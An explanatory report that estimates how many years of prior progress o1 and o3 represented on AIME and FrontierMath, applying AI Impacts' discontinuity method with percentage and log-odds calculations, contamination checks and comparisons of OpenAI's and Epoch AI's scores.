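# How many years of prior progress o1 and o3 made on AIME, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI

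## How is a jump in AI performance converted into years of progress?

o1 and o3 are large language models, programs that write text one fragment at a time. OpenAI, an American company, trained them to work through a problem in writing before answering. It announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and previewed o3 on 20 December 2024. Between them, the two models scored far above earlier language models on three tests: AIME, a mathematics competition for school students; FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; and ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles.

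In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, described o3's result as a "step-function increase" in AI capabilities. Percentage points alone can't show how far a result is above the earlier trend. A 30-point gain equals two years of progress if the best score had been rising by 15 points a year, but 30 years if it had been rising by one point a year. Dividing the gain by the earlier yearly rate gives a number of years, which has the same meaning on every test. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains this calculation in detail for the history of technology in general.

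### The models and the three tests

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps in ordinary text, before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems repeatedly, and the developer scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make the kinds that scored well more likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), this training made o1 better at catching its own mistakes, splitting hard steps into easier ones and switching approach when one failed. OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent thinking on each question.

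Inference compute per task is the computation used to answer one problem, excluding training. Outsiders can seldom observe it directly, so they use tokens (the fragments of text the model writes), the number of separate attempts, or the price. OpenAI tested o1 on AIME with a single attempt at each problem, then with a majority vote among 64 attempts, then with the best of 1,000 attempts as ranked by a second trained program. The single-attempt test gives what is here called the single-sample score, which is the average share of problems solved with one attempt at each. ARC Prize ran o3 on 100 puzzles with 6 attempts per puzzle and again with 1,024. The two runs used 33.5 million and 5.7 billion tokens, or about 335,000 and 57 million per puzzle. Price is the least reliable of these measures. ARC Prize restated the dollar cost of those runs twice in 2025, each time because it had switched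 to a different OpenAI price list. The compute used in a single attempt also varies between versions of a model. OpenAI (2024) reported that the o1 it sold to developers that December used on average 60% fewer reasoning tokens per request than the early version from September.

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a qualifying stage for the United States mathematical olympiad. Contestants have three hours for 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing is very unlikely to work. The organisers set two versions a year. One problem is worth 6.7 percentage points on a single version and 3.3 on the two combined. Such large steps make a trend harder to measure, although averaging over repeated attempts smooths the scores somewhat.

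FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing AI systems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released it in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote several hundred new problems for it and kept nearly all of them unpublished so that models could not have been trained on the solutions. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check. The harder ones can take a specialist hours or days, but about a quarter are in the easiest tier, which is roughly olympiad difficulty.

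ARC-AGI, introduced by the AI researcher François Chollet in 2019, is a set of puzzles that require almost no knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, with its own rule for turning the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, getting every cell right. ARC Prize presents the benchmark as a measure of how well a system adapts to tasks it has not seen before. It paid people roughly $5 to solve each puzzle. The 2024 results are for the first edition, ARC-AGI-1.

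The names o1 and o3 each cover several versions:

- **12 September 2024.** OpenAI announced o1, published its test scores, and released an early version, o1-preview.
- **5 December 2024.** The full o1 reached ChatGPT on the first of OpenAI's "12 Days" of announcements.
- **17 December 2024.** OpenAI offered developers o1-2024-12-17, a version with further training on top of the one in ChatGPT.
- **20 December 2024.** OpenAI previewed o3, and ARC Prize published results for this version, now known as o3-preview.
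- **16 April 2025.** OpenAI (2025) released o3 to the public.
- **10 June 2025.** OpenAI added o3-pro, a version of the released o3 that thinks for longer.

The name o3 refers to two different models, o3-preview and the o3 that OpenAI later released. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports OpenAI's confirmation that they are separate models. The released o3 accepts images, while o3-preview took only text. It also has extra training for chat and product use, and it cannot use as much computation per question. Scores for o3-preview therefore don't measure any model the public could use. OpenAI also plans to end developers' access to the released o3 and o3-pro on 11 December 2026.

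### From a score to a number of years

AI Impacts is a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which they updated until 2020, Katja Grace and her colleagues looked for sudden leaps in the history of ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies, in order to judge how likely one was in AI. Their procedure starts with a measure and the dates on which somebody broke the record for it. They then work out how fast the record had been rising, compare the newest record with the one before, and subtract the time that passed in between:

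discontinuity size = (new score − last record) / prior rate − years elapsed

The prior rate is the average yearly gain between a chosen starting record and the last record before the new result. In AI Impacts' example, a record stands at 600 units after rising by 2 units a year, and five years later a new development reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the prior rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. If the record had instead stayed at 600 for 100 years before a single invention added the same 200 units, the result would be 100 − 100 = 0, and AI Impacts would report no discontinuity.

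In this scheme, a jump worth 10 to 100 years of progress is a "moderate" discontinuity, and one worth 100 years or more is "large". Both count as "substantial". The example falls just short of "large".

Estimating the prior rate of progress takes the most judgement. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier points and takes the average rate between the first and last points of the chosen period, instead of fitting a line through all of them. This keeps the calculation transparent, but the result depends heavily on the starting point, which the researchers chose by eye. If a record was flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterwards, they might measure a 1992 result against the rate since 1967. For example, AI Impacts finds no discontinuity above ten years in land speed records when it treats them as one straight trend, but finds four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, when it treats them as several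 straight trends.

The assumed shape of the trend can matter even more. AI Impacts treats a curve as linear unless it bends upward, favors an exponential when in doubt, and rarely considers other shapes. The *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship far bigger than any other ship of its time, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, which accelerates faster than any exponential, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

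A jump can be a one-off step above the old trend line (a level jump) or the start of a lasting rise in the yearly rate (a slope change). A single new record isn't enough to tell which it is, so AI Impacts accepts a faster trend only after two surprising results in a row, and measures against it from the next record onward. Suppose the record in the example had begun at 500 units, fifty years before it reached 600, and another development reaches 1,000 units two years after the jump to 800. The average rate from the beginning to the first jump is 300 units in 55 years, or about 5.5 a year, so the second gain of 200 units comes about 35 years early. If AI Impacts had adopted the new pace of 40 units a year immediately, the same gain would have been 3 years early. This matters for o3, which arrived three months after o1. On any test where o1 had already made a jump, o3 is the second surprise,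 and the years of progress credited to it depend heavily on whether it is still measured against the old trend.

Finally, a researcher judged whether each discontinuity was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend, and many were not. When the earlier data are sparse or noisy, almost any line through them is a guess, so it isn't surprising when a new point misses the line.

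AI Impacts uses the best result known at each date. For ships or bridges, it is fairly clear which results are eligible, but for an AI benchmark someone has to choose the comparison set, the systems whose earlier records define the trend. The set might include only unaided language models, or any program, including one that a competitor built for that single test. A wider set usually means a higher previous record and a smaller gain.

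### The threshold rate

Sometimes the earlier record is too thin to give a prior rate worth trusting. The formula is still useful if one turns it round and looks for the rate at which a given gain would be worth exactly ten years. Setting the discontinuity size to 10 and solving gives

threshold rate = (new score − last record) / (10 + years elapsed)

The gain counts as more than ten years of progress only if earlier progress was slower than the threshold rate. In the 600-to-800 example, the threshold rate is 200 / 15, or 13.3 units a year, far above the actual rate of 2. For the hundred-year class, the divisor is 105 and the threshold rate is 1.9 units a year. The actual rate is slightly higher, so the jump of 95 years falls short of that class. The term "threshold rate" and these figures are not from AI Impacts. Here and below, a number marked "arithmetic" is calculated from the formula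 and the inputs beside it and does not appear in any source.

Turning the formula round means one no longer has to know the prior rate, only whether it was above or below a threshold, which is often much easier to argue about. AI Impacts reasoned in a similar way about the *Great Eastern*. It had no long series for the largest ship of any kind, but it did have one for the Royal Navy's largest warships, and it knew that one of these had recently been the largest ship in the world. The overall record could never be below the navy's, and the two had recently been level, so the overall record could not have been rising faster. The navy's rate was therefore an upper limit, and even at that rate the *Great Eastern* was a discontinuity.

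Suppose a new model gains 50 points on a test scored in percent, one year after the last record. The model is at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend if it made at least 11 years of progress in that one year. This requires that scores had been rising by no more than 50 / 11, or about 4.5 points a year. The model was therefore ten years ahead if the earlier pace was 2 points a year, but not if it was 10. People who disagree about the exact pace can still agree on whether the model was ten years ahead if they agree on whether the pace was above this threshold.

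### How often earlier technologies jumped

AI Impacts examined 38 trends from 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial discontinuity, and 15 had a large one. The researchers counted 88 substantial discontinuities but judged only 20 to be robust, and only 14 to be both robust and large. Those 14 occurred in 12 of the trends (32%) and came from ten events, including the *Great Eastern*, the first transatlantic telegraph cables and the first nuclear weapons. The nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in explosive energy per unit of weight.

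Grace and her colleagues describe their frequencies, including the 32%, as something like an upper bound on how often technologies leap, because they went looking for leaps, partly by asking the public for suggestions and offering a bounty. Many of the series also run for centuries, which gives them more time to include a leap. On average, 1.4% of new records produced a large robust discontinuity, and that figure is a better guide to how surprising a single result should be. The same selection bias affects AIME, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, which people discuss in connection with o1 and o3 because the scores leapt.

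Two of the 38 trends concerned AI. The strength of the best chess program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list showed no discontinuity above ten years between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition also showed none in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition for labelling photographs, although many people in the field remember that win as a break with the past.

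Jumps often coincided with a change in the rate of progress. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until a new family of materials appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. The annual gain in the airspeed record went from 16 miles per hour to 129. In such cases, the size of the first jump is less interesting than the new rate, because later records result from that rate.

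### What percentage scores do to the count

Unlike ship sizes, test scores have a maximum of 100%, and the same amount of progress adds fewer points as scores approach it. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* expresses doubt that error rates fall in a straight line, because going from 50% wrong to 49% should be easier than going from 2% to 1%. Both are drops of one percentage point, so they count equally on the raw percentage scale.

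The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, or ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share solved. Unlike a percentage, it has no upper limit. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 90% about 2.2, and a score of 99% about 4.6. Going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, nearly eighteen times the 0.04 added by going from 50% to 51%.

AlexNet shows how changing the scale affects a real result. The winning programs mislabelled 28.2% of the images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% in 2012. AI Impacts tried the raw error, its logarithm and its reciprocal. The log-odds row and the unrounded figures were calculated for this report.

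| Scale | Gain 2010–2011 | Gain 2011–2012 | Discontinuity size | AI Impacts' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| Log-odds of a correct label | 0.12 | 0.57 | 3.7 years | none |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4.1 years | 4 years |
| 1 / error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 years | 6 years |

The number of years doubles from the top row to the bottom, and three yearly results are not enough to determine which row is right. All four rows give less than ten years, though, so the conclusion is the same whichever is right.

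Log-odds also has a problem at the low end of the scale. It is undefined for a score of 0%, because zero has no logarithm, and hard benchmarks tend to begin at or near 0%. An analyst can substitute a small positive score for the zero, but the result then depends heavily on the score chosen. In an invented example, the record on a test rises from 0% to 10% in two years, and a year later a new model scores 50%. On the raw scale, the prior rate is 5 points a year and the discontinuity size is 40 / 5 − 1, or 7 years. On log-odds, the discontinuity size is 0.4 years if 0.5% replaces the zero. If 0.1% replaces it, the size is slightly below zero, so the new model is no longer ahead of the trend. The results differ so much because log-odds stretches the bottom of the scale as well as the top. The rise from almost nothing to 10% becomes a large gain, which raises the prior rate and makes the later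 jump equal to fewer years of progress.

Zeros are a problem on the raw scale too. If the record stayed at 0%, the prior rate of progress was zero, and dividing any gain by zero gives an infinite number of years.

Few AI benchmarks have existed for ten years, and FrontierMath had existed for about six weeks when OpenAI previewed o3. AIME dates from 1983, but language models' scores on it go back only a few years. With records this short, a claim of more than ten years' progress extrapolates far beyond the observed data.

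A ten-year jump is also harder to find on a young benchmark. Scores on a percentage test can rise by at most 100 points, so if they had already been rising by more than 10 points a year, no new model can produce a ten-year jump, even if no time has passed since the last record. Suppose a benchmark's record starts at 0% and rises for two years, and a year later a new model solves every problem. The method finds more than ten years of progress only if the last record was below 15.4% (100 × 2 / (2 + 10 + 1)). If the last record was 30%, the perfect score is worth 3.7 years (70 / 15, minus the year that passed). Finding no ten-year discontinuity on a young test may therefore reflect how quickly earlier scores rose, whatever the new model achieved. AlexNet had only two earlier years of competition behind it, and AI Impacts called the shape of the curve before it "entirely ambiguous".

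## How many years of progress was o1's AIME score worth?

When OpenAI announced o1, it compared the model's results on the 2024 AIME with those of GPT-4o, a conventional language model released four months earlier, on 13 May 2024. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, or 1.8 out of 15. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74%, or 11.1 out of 15. Based on the same earlier scores, that gain of 62 percentage points equals about 11 years of progress measured in percentage points, but about one year measured in log-odds.

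### The scores and their settings

GPT-4o's 12% score is slightly uncertain. An appendix to OpenAI's announcement lists GPT-4o at 9.3% with a single attempt and 13.4% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and neither matches 12%. It also lists o1-preview at 44.6% and o1 at 74.4%. The single-attempt gain from GPT-4o to o1 is therefore 62 points if GPT-4o scored 12%, or 65.1 points if it scored 9.3%.

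Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, got results close to OpenAI's. Its *AIME* leaderboard covers the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 papers. Vals AI ran each model eight times on each year's problems and averaged the single-attempt scores. GPT-4o's August 2024 version scored 14.0%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 10.0%, and o1 scored 71.5%.

How the score was measured matters more for o3. OpenAI announced a score of 96.7% for o3-preview in December 2024. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), a newsletter article published the same day, warned that readers often misread the bars in OpenAI's charts for these models. The solid part shows the score for single attempts, and the shaded part shows the score for a majority vote among 64. On these charts, o1 scores 74% on single attempts and 83% by majority vote, so subtracting its single-attempt score from o3-preview's 96.7%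 could be misleading without knowing which measure the 96.7% uses.

OpenAI reported that the released o3, using tools, scored 95.2% on the 2024 AIME papers and 98.4% on the 2025 papers. There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products, lists 91.6% for 2024 but doesn't state the test setting. The figure to compare with o1's 71.5% is Vals AI's 85.3% for o3 over both years, because Vals AI ran both models in the same way.

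Letting models use tools changes what the exam measures. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* cites the last problem on one of the 2025 exams, which asks for the number of triples of whole numbers up to 729 whose cubes sum to a multiple of 2,187. A short computer program can count them. No model in Epoch AI's data had ever solved the problem without running code.

### The trend before o1

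Estimating the rate of progress before o1 requires at least two earlier scores, and GPT-4o's is only one. The closest exam with scores for older models is Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, a practice version of AIME with the same format. Its 45 problems come from three unofficial exam papers written by students in a training programme for mathematical olympiads. Epoch AI runs most models on it 16 times and averages the results.

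The second series in the table below is MATH Level 5, the 1,324 hardest problems in the test portion of a larger collection. According to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, these come from several school competitions, including AIME, but are easier than the mock papers. The two columns show scores on different exams, so a point on one isn't equivalent to a point on the other.

| Model | Release date | Mock AIME | MATH Level 5 |
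|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 (13 June 2023 for the version in the last column) | 1% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | – | 36% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 5% | 34% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, updated | 9 April 2024 | 7% | – |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 6% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | – | 46% |
| Early o1 models | 12 September 2024 | 31% | 68% (o1-preview), 81% (o1-mini) |

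The mock scores come from Epoch AI's pages *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)*, *GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024)* and *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)*. The MATH scores come from an older set of Epoch AI runs. Scores from its newer runs differ by a few points (51% for GPT-4o, for example).

Conventional models had scored only slightly above the minimum on the mock papers. Epoch AI describes their progress as fairly slow and finds that reasoning models substantially exceed the trend. The jump is clear, but its size in years is harder to establish because that requires a number for the earlier rate of progress.

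### The count in percentage points

The record on Mock AIME went from 1% to 7% between 14 March 2023 and 9 April 2024, which is 1.073 years. Using that pace for the real AIME gives

prior rate = (7 − 1) / 1.073 = 5.59 points a year

discontinuity size = (74 − 12) / 5.59 − 0.33 = 10.8 years (arithmetic)

The appendix's scores of 9.3% and 74.4% give 11.3 years. Either way, o1 barely qualifies as a moderate discontinuity in AI Impacts' scheme, where the threshold is ten years.

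Rounding alone could put the discontinuity above or below ten years. A gain of 62 points after a third of a year exceeds ten years of progress only if the prior rate was below 62 / 10.33, or 6.0 points a year. The mock series gives a rate of 5.59. But Epoch AI publishes these scores as whole percentages, so the true rise from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo could be anywhere from 5 to 7 points. That puts the prior rate between 4.7 and 6.5 points a year and the discontinuity between 13.0 and 9.2 years.

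This calculation also takes the prior rate from the mock papers but o1's gain from the real ones. The mock papers are harder, with GPT-4o solving 6% of their problems and 9% to 14% of the real ones, so the same improvement in a model probably added fewer points on the mock papers. If so, the prior rate on the real AIME was higher than 5.59, and o1's lead in years was smaller.

One can avoid the mixture by assuming a score for GPT-4 on the 2024 AIME. GPT-4o came 1.166 years after GPT-4. If GPT-4 would have scored 1%, the rate of progress up to GPT-4o's 12% was 9.43 points a year, and o1 was 6.2 years ahead (arithmetic). A higher score for GPT-4 makes o1's lead longer, because it means that progress before o1 was slower. For o1 to be more than ten years ahead, GPT-4 would have needed at least 5%, or only about 2% if GPT-4o's score is taken as 9.3%. A score of 2% is quite possible, since the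 real papers are easier than the mock ones on which GPT-4 scored 1%.

The estimate is smaller if it uses only the mock papers. An early o1 model scored 31% on them, which is 24 points above the record and a calculated 3.9 years ahead of the trend. That model was weaker than the o1 that scored 74%, so this result isn't a correction to the other two. On the real AIME, o1-preview scored 44.6%, which is 35.3 points above GPT-4o, or 6.0 years of progress at the mock-paper rate.

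MATH Level 5 gives by far the smallest number of years. The record there rose from 21% to 48% in eleven months, or 29.4 points a year. o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released alongside o1-preview, scored 81%. That was 33 points above the record, a calculated lead of only 0.8 years. The gain would have put o1-mini ten years ahead if the record had been rising by 3.2 points a year, but it was rising nine times as fast. No model could have been ten years ahead on this benchmark, since even a perfect score would have been only 1.4 years ahead.

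Models therefore improved a great deal at competition mathematics between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Very little of that improvement showed up on AIME-style exams, because most of the problems were still too hard for them. A model that goes from failing a hard problem badly to nearly solving it scores zero both times. This is part of the reason AIME scores rose slowly before o1, and so part of the reason o1's gain equals as much as 10.8 years of prior progress.

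### The count in log-odds

Log-odds gives more weight to progress near the floor. GPT-4 solved one mock problem for every 99 it missed, and GPT-4 Turbo one for every 13. In log-odds this is a rise from −4.60 to −2.59, or 1.87 a year. On the real AIME, o1 moved from GPT-4o's −1.99 to 1.05, a gain of 3.04:

discontinuity size = 3.04 / 1.87 − 0.33 = 1.3 years (arithmetic)

The threshold rate on this scale is 3.04 / 10.33, or 0.29 a year, and the prior rate was more than six times that. Rounding can't account for the gap. If GPT-4's 1% and GPT-4 Turbo's 7% are each off by up to half a point, the result ranges from 0.8 to 1.8 years.

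| Source of the prior rate | New result | Prior rate, in points a year | Discontinuity in points (arithmetic) | Discontinuity in log-odds (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME | o1 on the 2024 AIME, 12% to 74% | 5.6 | 10.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 2024 AIME, assuming 1% for GPT-4 | o1 on the 2024 AIME, 12% to 74% | 9.4 | 6.2 years | 1.0 years |
| Mock AIME | Early o1 model on Mock AIME, 7% to 31% | 5.6 | 3.9 years | 0.5 years |
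| MATH Level 5 | o1-mini on MATH Level 5, 48% to 81% | 29.4 | 0.8 years | 0.8 years |

MATH Level 5 gives some reason to prefer log-odds for AIME. Its scores before o1 lay between 21% and 48%, where percentages and log-odds behave alike, and both scales give 0.8 years. The AIME scores give a similar answer in log-odds, but one eight to thirteen times as large in points.

The rows are not directly comparable, however, because the MATH row uses o1-mini and the first two use the full o1. OpenAI reported that the full model scored 94.8% on problems from MATH as a whole, which should be close to an upper limit for Level 5, the hardest level. If o1 had scored 94.8% on Level 5, it would have been 1.3 years ahead in points and 1.9 in log-odds (arithmetic), which is more than 0.8 years but far less than ten.

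### The starting point and the number of problems

All of the Mock AIME counts start from GPT-4's 1%, but when Epoch AI compared GPT-4 with GPT-5, it had no Mock AIME result for the original GPT-4 and began with the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo instead. Without the 1%, the record starts with Claude 3 Opus and rises from 5% to 7% in 40 days, or 18.3 points a year. At that rate, o1 is only 3.1 years ahead, measured in points (arithmetic).

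Starting further back has the opposite effect. Suppose GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020, would have scored 0%. The record would then have taken 3.8 years to reach 7%, and o1 would be more than 30 years ahead. The formula allows both extremes, but the long flat start makes o1 look extraordinary, and the 40-day window is too short to take seriously. GPT-4 is therefore the least bad starting point.

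Later evidence suggests that progress in conventional models was also speeding up. A non-reasoning Google model scored 23% on the mock papers, but it was released on 24 September 2024, twelve days after o1-preview, so it does not count as an earlier record. Scores rose by 14.4 points a year from GPT-4 to this model. If conventional methods could have kept up that rate, o1 was 4.0 years ahead (arithmetic). Scores on the real AIME show less acceleration. Vals AI measured 18.8% and 17.3% for the two Gemini 1.5 models that Google released on 24 September, only a few points above GPT-4o.

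Each exam also has only 15 problems. If one treats these as a random sample of those the organisers might have set, the standard error of a score p on n problems is at most √(p(1 − p)/n). For a single exam, this limit is 8.4 percentage points for GPT-4o's 12% and 11.3 for o1's 74%. For the year's two exams together, it is 5.9 and 8.0. Repeated attempts reduce the error from luck on each attempt, but not the error from the choice of problems.

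With 30 problems, o1's gain of 62 points has a standard error of at most 10 points, so the gain is too large to be explained by chance. Lowering or raising it by one standard error changes the estimate of 10.8 years to 9.0 or 12.5 (arithmetic).

The prior rate is much less certain. A rise from 1% to 7% on 45 problems is fewer than three problems. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the rise is about 4 points, so the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 9.4 points a year. o1's lead works out to 34 years at the low rate and 6 at the high rate. The MATH series is much more precise because it has many more problems, and the standard error of GPT-4o's 48% is at most 1.4 points.

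### Exposure to published problems

AIME problems and solutions appear online soon after each contest. The 2024 problems had been public for about seven months when OpenAI announced o1, and they are probably in the training data of most leading models. If o1 was trained on some of them, its 74% score overstates its ability.

o1 can't have seen the 2025 AIME problems, because contestants sat those papers in February 2025, after OpenAI had finished the model. Vals AI published an average that weights 2024 and 2025 equally. o1 averaged 71.5%, so it must have scored at least 42.9% in 2025, even if it got every 2024 problem right. GPT-4o scored at most 27.9% in 2025, and that assumes it scored zero in 2024. o1 therefore beat GPT-4o by at least 15 percentage points on the 2025 problems.

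A realistic estimate is much higher. Subtracting OpenAI's 2024 scores from Vals AI's two-year totals leaves about 69% for o1 and 16% for GPT-4o on the 2025 papers. That reduces the gain from 62 points to 53, or 9.1 years at the mock rate. The split is rough because Vals AI used its own prompt and possibly different model versions. It suggests that exposure explains at most a small part of the jump, though enough to bring the estimate below ten years.

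As a further check, MathArena independently tests models on newly set competitions. Epoch AI combined MathArena's results on the 2025 AIME and the 2025 HMMT, a university-run contest for school students, with its own results on the mock papers. In mid-2025, the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini tied at 85% on this composite, and the newer Grok 4 reached 88%. A year earlier, according to Epoch AI, language models could solve only the easiest of these problems. Reasoning models that had only memorised old contests would not have done so well on new ones. But the later a model came out, the more chance its developer had to train on the 2025 problems too.

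Exposure to test problems can also distort the earlier trend. Epoch AI warns that many developers have fine-tuned models on material that may overlap with MATH Level 5. If this raised scores faster than real ability during 2023 and 2024, the prior rate of 29.4 points a year is too high, and o1-mini's lead of 0.8 years is too short. The mock papers have less of this problem in the early part of the series, because two thirds of their problems come from the 2025 editions, which the models of 2023 and early 2024 are very unlikely to have seen.

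### The gain from o1 to o3

AIME's maximum score limits the count for o3. A perfect score would have been only 26 points above o1's 74%. At the pre-o1 pace of 5.59 points a year, that gain equals 4.4 years of progress after subtracting the just over three months between the two announcements (arithmetic). At that rate, no AIME score could have put o3 ten years ahead of o1.

The actual gains were smaller. If OpenAI's 96.7% was a single-sample score, o3-preview was 22.7 points above o1 and 3.8 years ahead of the old trend. If it was a majority-vote score, it should be compared with o1's 83%, and the lead is about 2 years. The released o3 came four months after OpenAI offered o1 to developers and scored 13.8 points higher in the Vals AI tests. That put it 2.1 years ahead of the trend measured in points, but only 0.1 years ahead measured in log-odds. These gains and leads are all calculated.

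These figures leave o1 out of the prior rate. AI Impacts would include it, since o1 held the record by then. If we assume GPT-4 scored 1%, including o1 makes the average rate from March 2023 to September 2024 48.7 points a year. At that rate, even a perfect score from o3-preview would have been only 0.3 years ahead of the trend (arithmetic). So o3 continued the rapid rise that o1 began, but o1's score left too little room for improvement on AIME to show whether o3 did more than that.

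There is some evidence that the yearly rate had risen permanently. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. This scale has no maximum. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), that length was 50 to 200 minutes or more in mathematics contests, science questions and programming, and it was doubling every two to six months. METR cautions that the result for any one benchmark is fairly noisy.

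### AIME scores in 2026

By 16 April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the Vals AI table with 98.1%, followed by GPT-5.2 and Muse Spark with 96.9% each. Vals AI has since archived the test and no longer runs it on new models. The best scores Epoch AI lists are 100% on Mock AIME and 98% on MATH Level 5.

A new model can improve on a score of 98.1% by at most 1.9 points, or about one problem in 60. That gain would be worth at least ten years of progress only if the record had previously been rising by no more than 0.19 points a year. It would also be smaller than the variation in scores that comes from which problems happen to be chosen. Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't help, because a perfect score has no finite log-odds, which makes the difference between 59 and 60 correct answers infinite.

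## Did o3's FrontierMath score break a trend?

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3-preview had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's chart, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, showed a previous record of 2.0%. Epoch AI had published the benchmark only six weeks earlier, so there was no earlier rate of progress to compare with. Nobody could have said how many years of progress the 23.2-point gain was worth, although a gain that size on such hard problems looked like a break with the past.

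### Only one earlier level

Calculating the rate of progress before o3 requires at least two earlier record scores from different dates. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), in which Epoch AI introduced the benchmark, reported results for six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1-preview. All six could run Python code while they worked, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. The models came out over several months, but we can't tell whether the record rose during that time if we know only that none scored above 2%.

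Scores this low also depend on very few problems. One version of the benchmark from November 2024 had 180 problems, so a score of 2% would mean fewer than four correct answers. Epoch AI designed each problem so that a guess would have less than a 1% chance of being right, but even one lucky guess would noticeably change a score this low.

The 2% record came from a narrow set of models. According to *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, an essay on o3's results, Google's AlphaProof, which had done well on olympiad problems, had apparently never attempted FrontierMath. Epoch AI's November results also left out the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said at the o3 announcement that every available model scored below 2%. Epoch AI's later tests cast doubt on that claim. In the April 2025 ranking reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's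 o3: AI Benchmark Discrepancy Reveals Gaps in Performance Claims* (Crouse, 2025), o1 comes directly after the released o3, which scored about 10%. If o1 could already solve several percent of the problems in December, o3-preview's real gain was smaller than 23 points.

### How slow earlier progress would have to be

The threshold rate can still be calculated. If o1-preview set the 2% record when it came out on 12 September 2024, o3-preview followed 0.27 years later:

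threshold rate = (25.2 − 2.0) / (10 + 0.27) = 2.3 points a year (arithmetic)

Scores can't fall below 0%, so the record can't have risen by more than 2 points before o3-preview. A 2-point rise over more than about 0.9 years is slower than the threshold rate. If the trend is measured from any date before late October 2023, o3-preview is therefore more than ten years ahead on the percentage scale, whatever the models of that time would have scored.

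The measured scores start too late to show whether o3 broke a trend. Epoch AI retroactively tested some older models, but the oldest listed in Our World in Data's *Share of expert-level FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) is the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024. The table below assumes that the record rose from 0% at each starting date to 2% with o1-preview. The last column uses a score of 10% for o3-preview, for reasons explained below.

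| Starting model | Prior rate, in points a year | Discontinuity at 25.2% (arithmetic) | Discontinuity at 10% (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 8.7 | 2.4 years | 0.6 years |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.3 | 17.1 years | 5.7 years |
| GPT-3, mid-2020 | 0.5 | 49 years | 17 years |

None of these counts is robust. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score were 1% instead of 0%, a difference of only about two problems, the 2.4 years in the first row would become 5.1. If it were 2%, the prior rate would be zero and the count would be infinite.

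The longer periods begin with a long stretch of flat scores, as on AIME. Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to be too hard for the models of 2024, so the 49-year figure mostly measures how far beyond the earlier models' abilities Epoch AI set the difficulty.

o3-preview's gain is 2.80 in log-odds. With the trend measured from GPT-4, that puts o3-preview 2.7 years ahead of trend if GPT-4 would have scored 0.5%, or 5.7 years ahead if it would have scored 1%. The lead works out to more than ten years only if GPT-4 would have scored above about 1.3%. GPT-4's true score could easily have been on either side of 1.3%, and a test of 180 problems can't distinguish 1% from 1.3%.

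### Why OpenAI's scores were higher than Epoch AI's

OpenAI ran the December test itself. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10%. The gap was even wider for o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a former olympiad medallist, OpenAI reported over 32% for o3-mini on the first attempt, while Epoch AI measured 11%.

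Chance can't explain gaps this large. The standard error from the choice of problems is at most 1.8 points for a score of 10% on 290 problems and 3.2 points for 25.2% on 180 (arithmetic). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests the gaps may exist because OpenAI used a better scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), more computation, or different problems.

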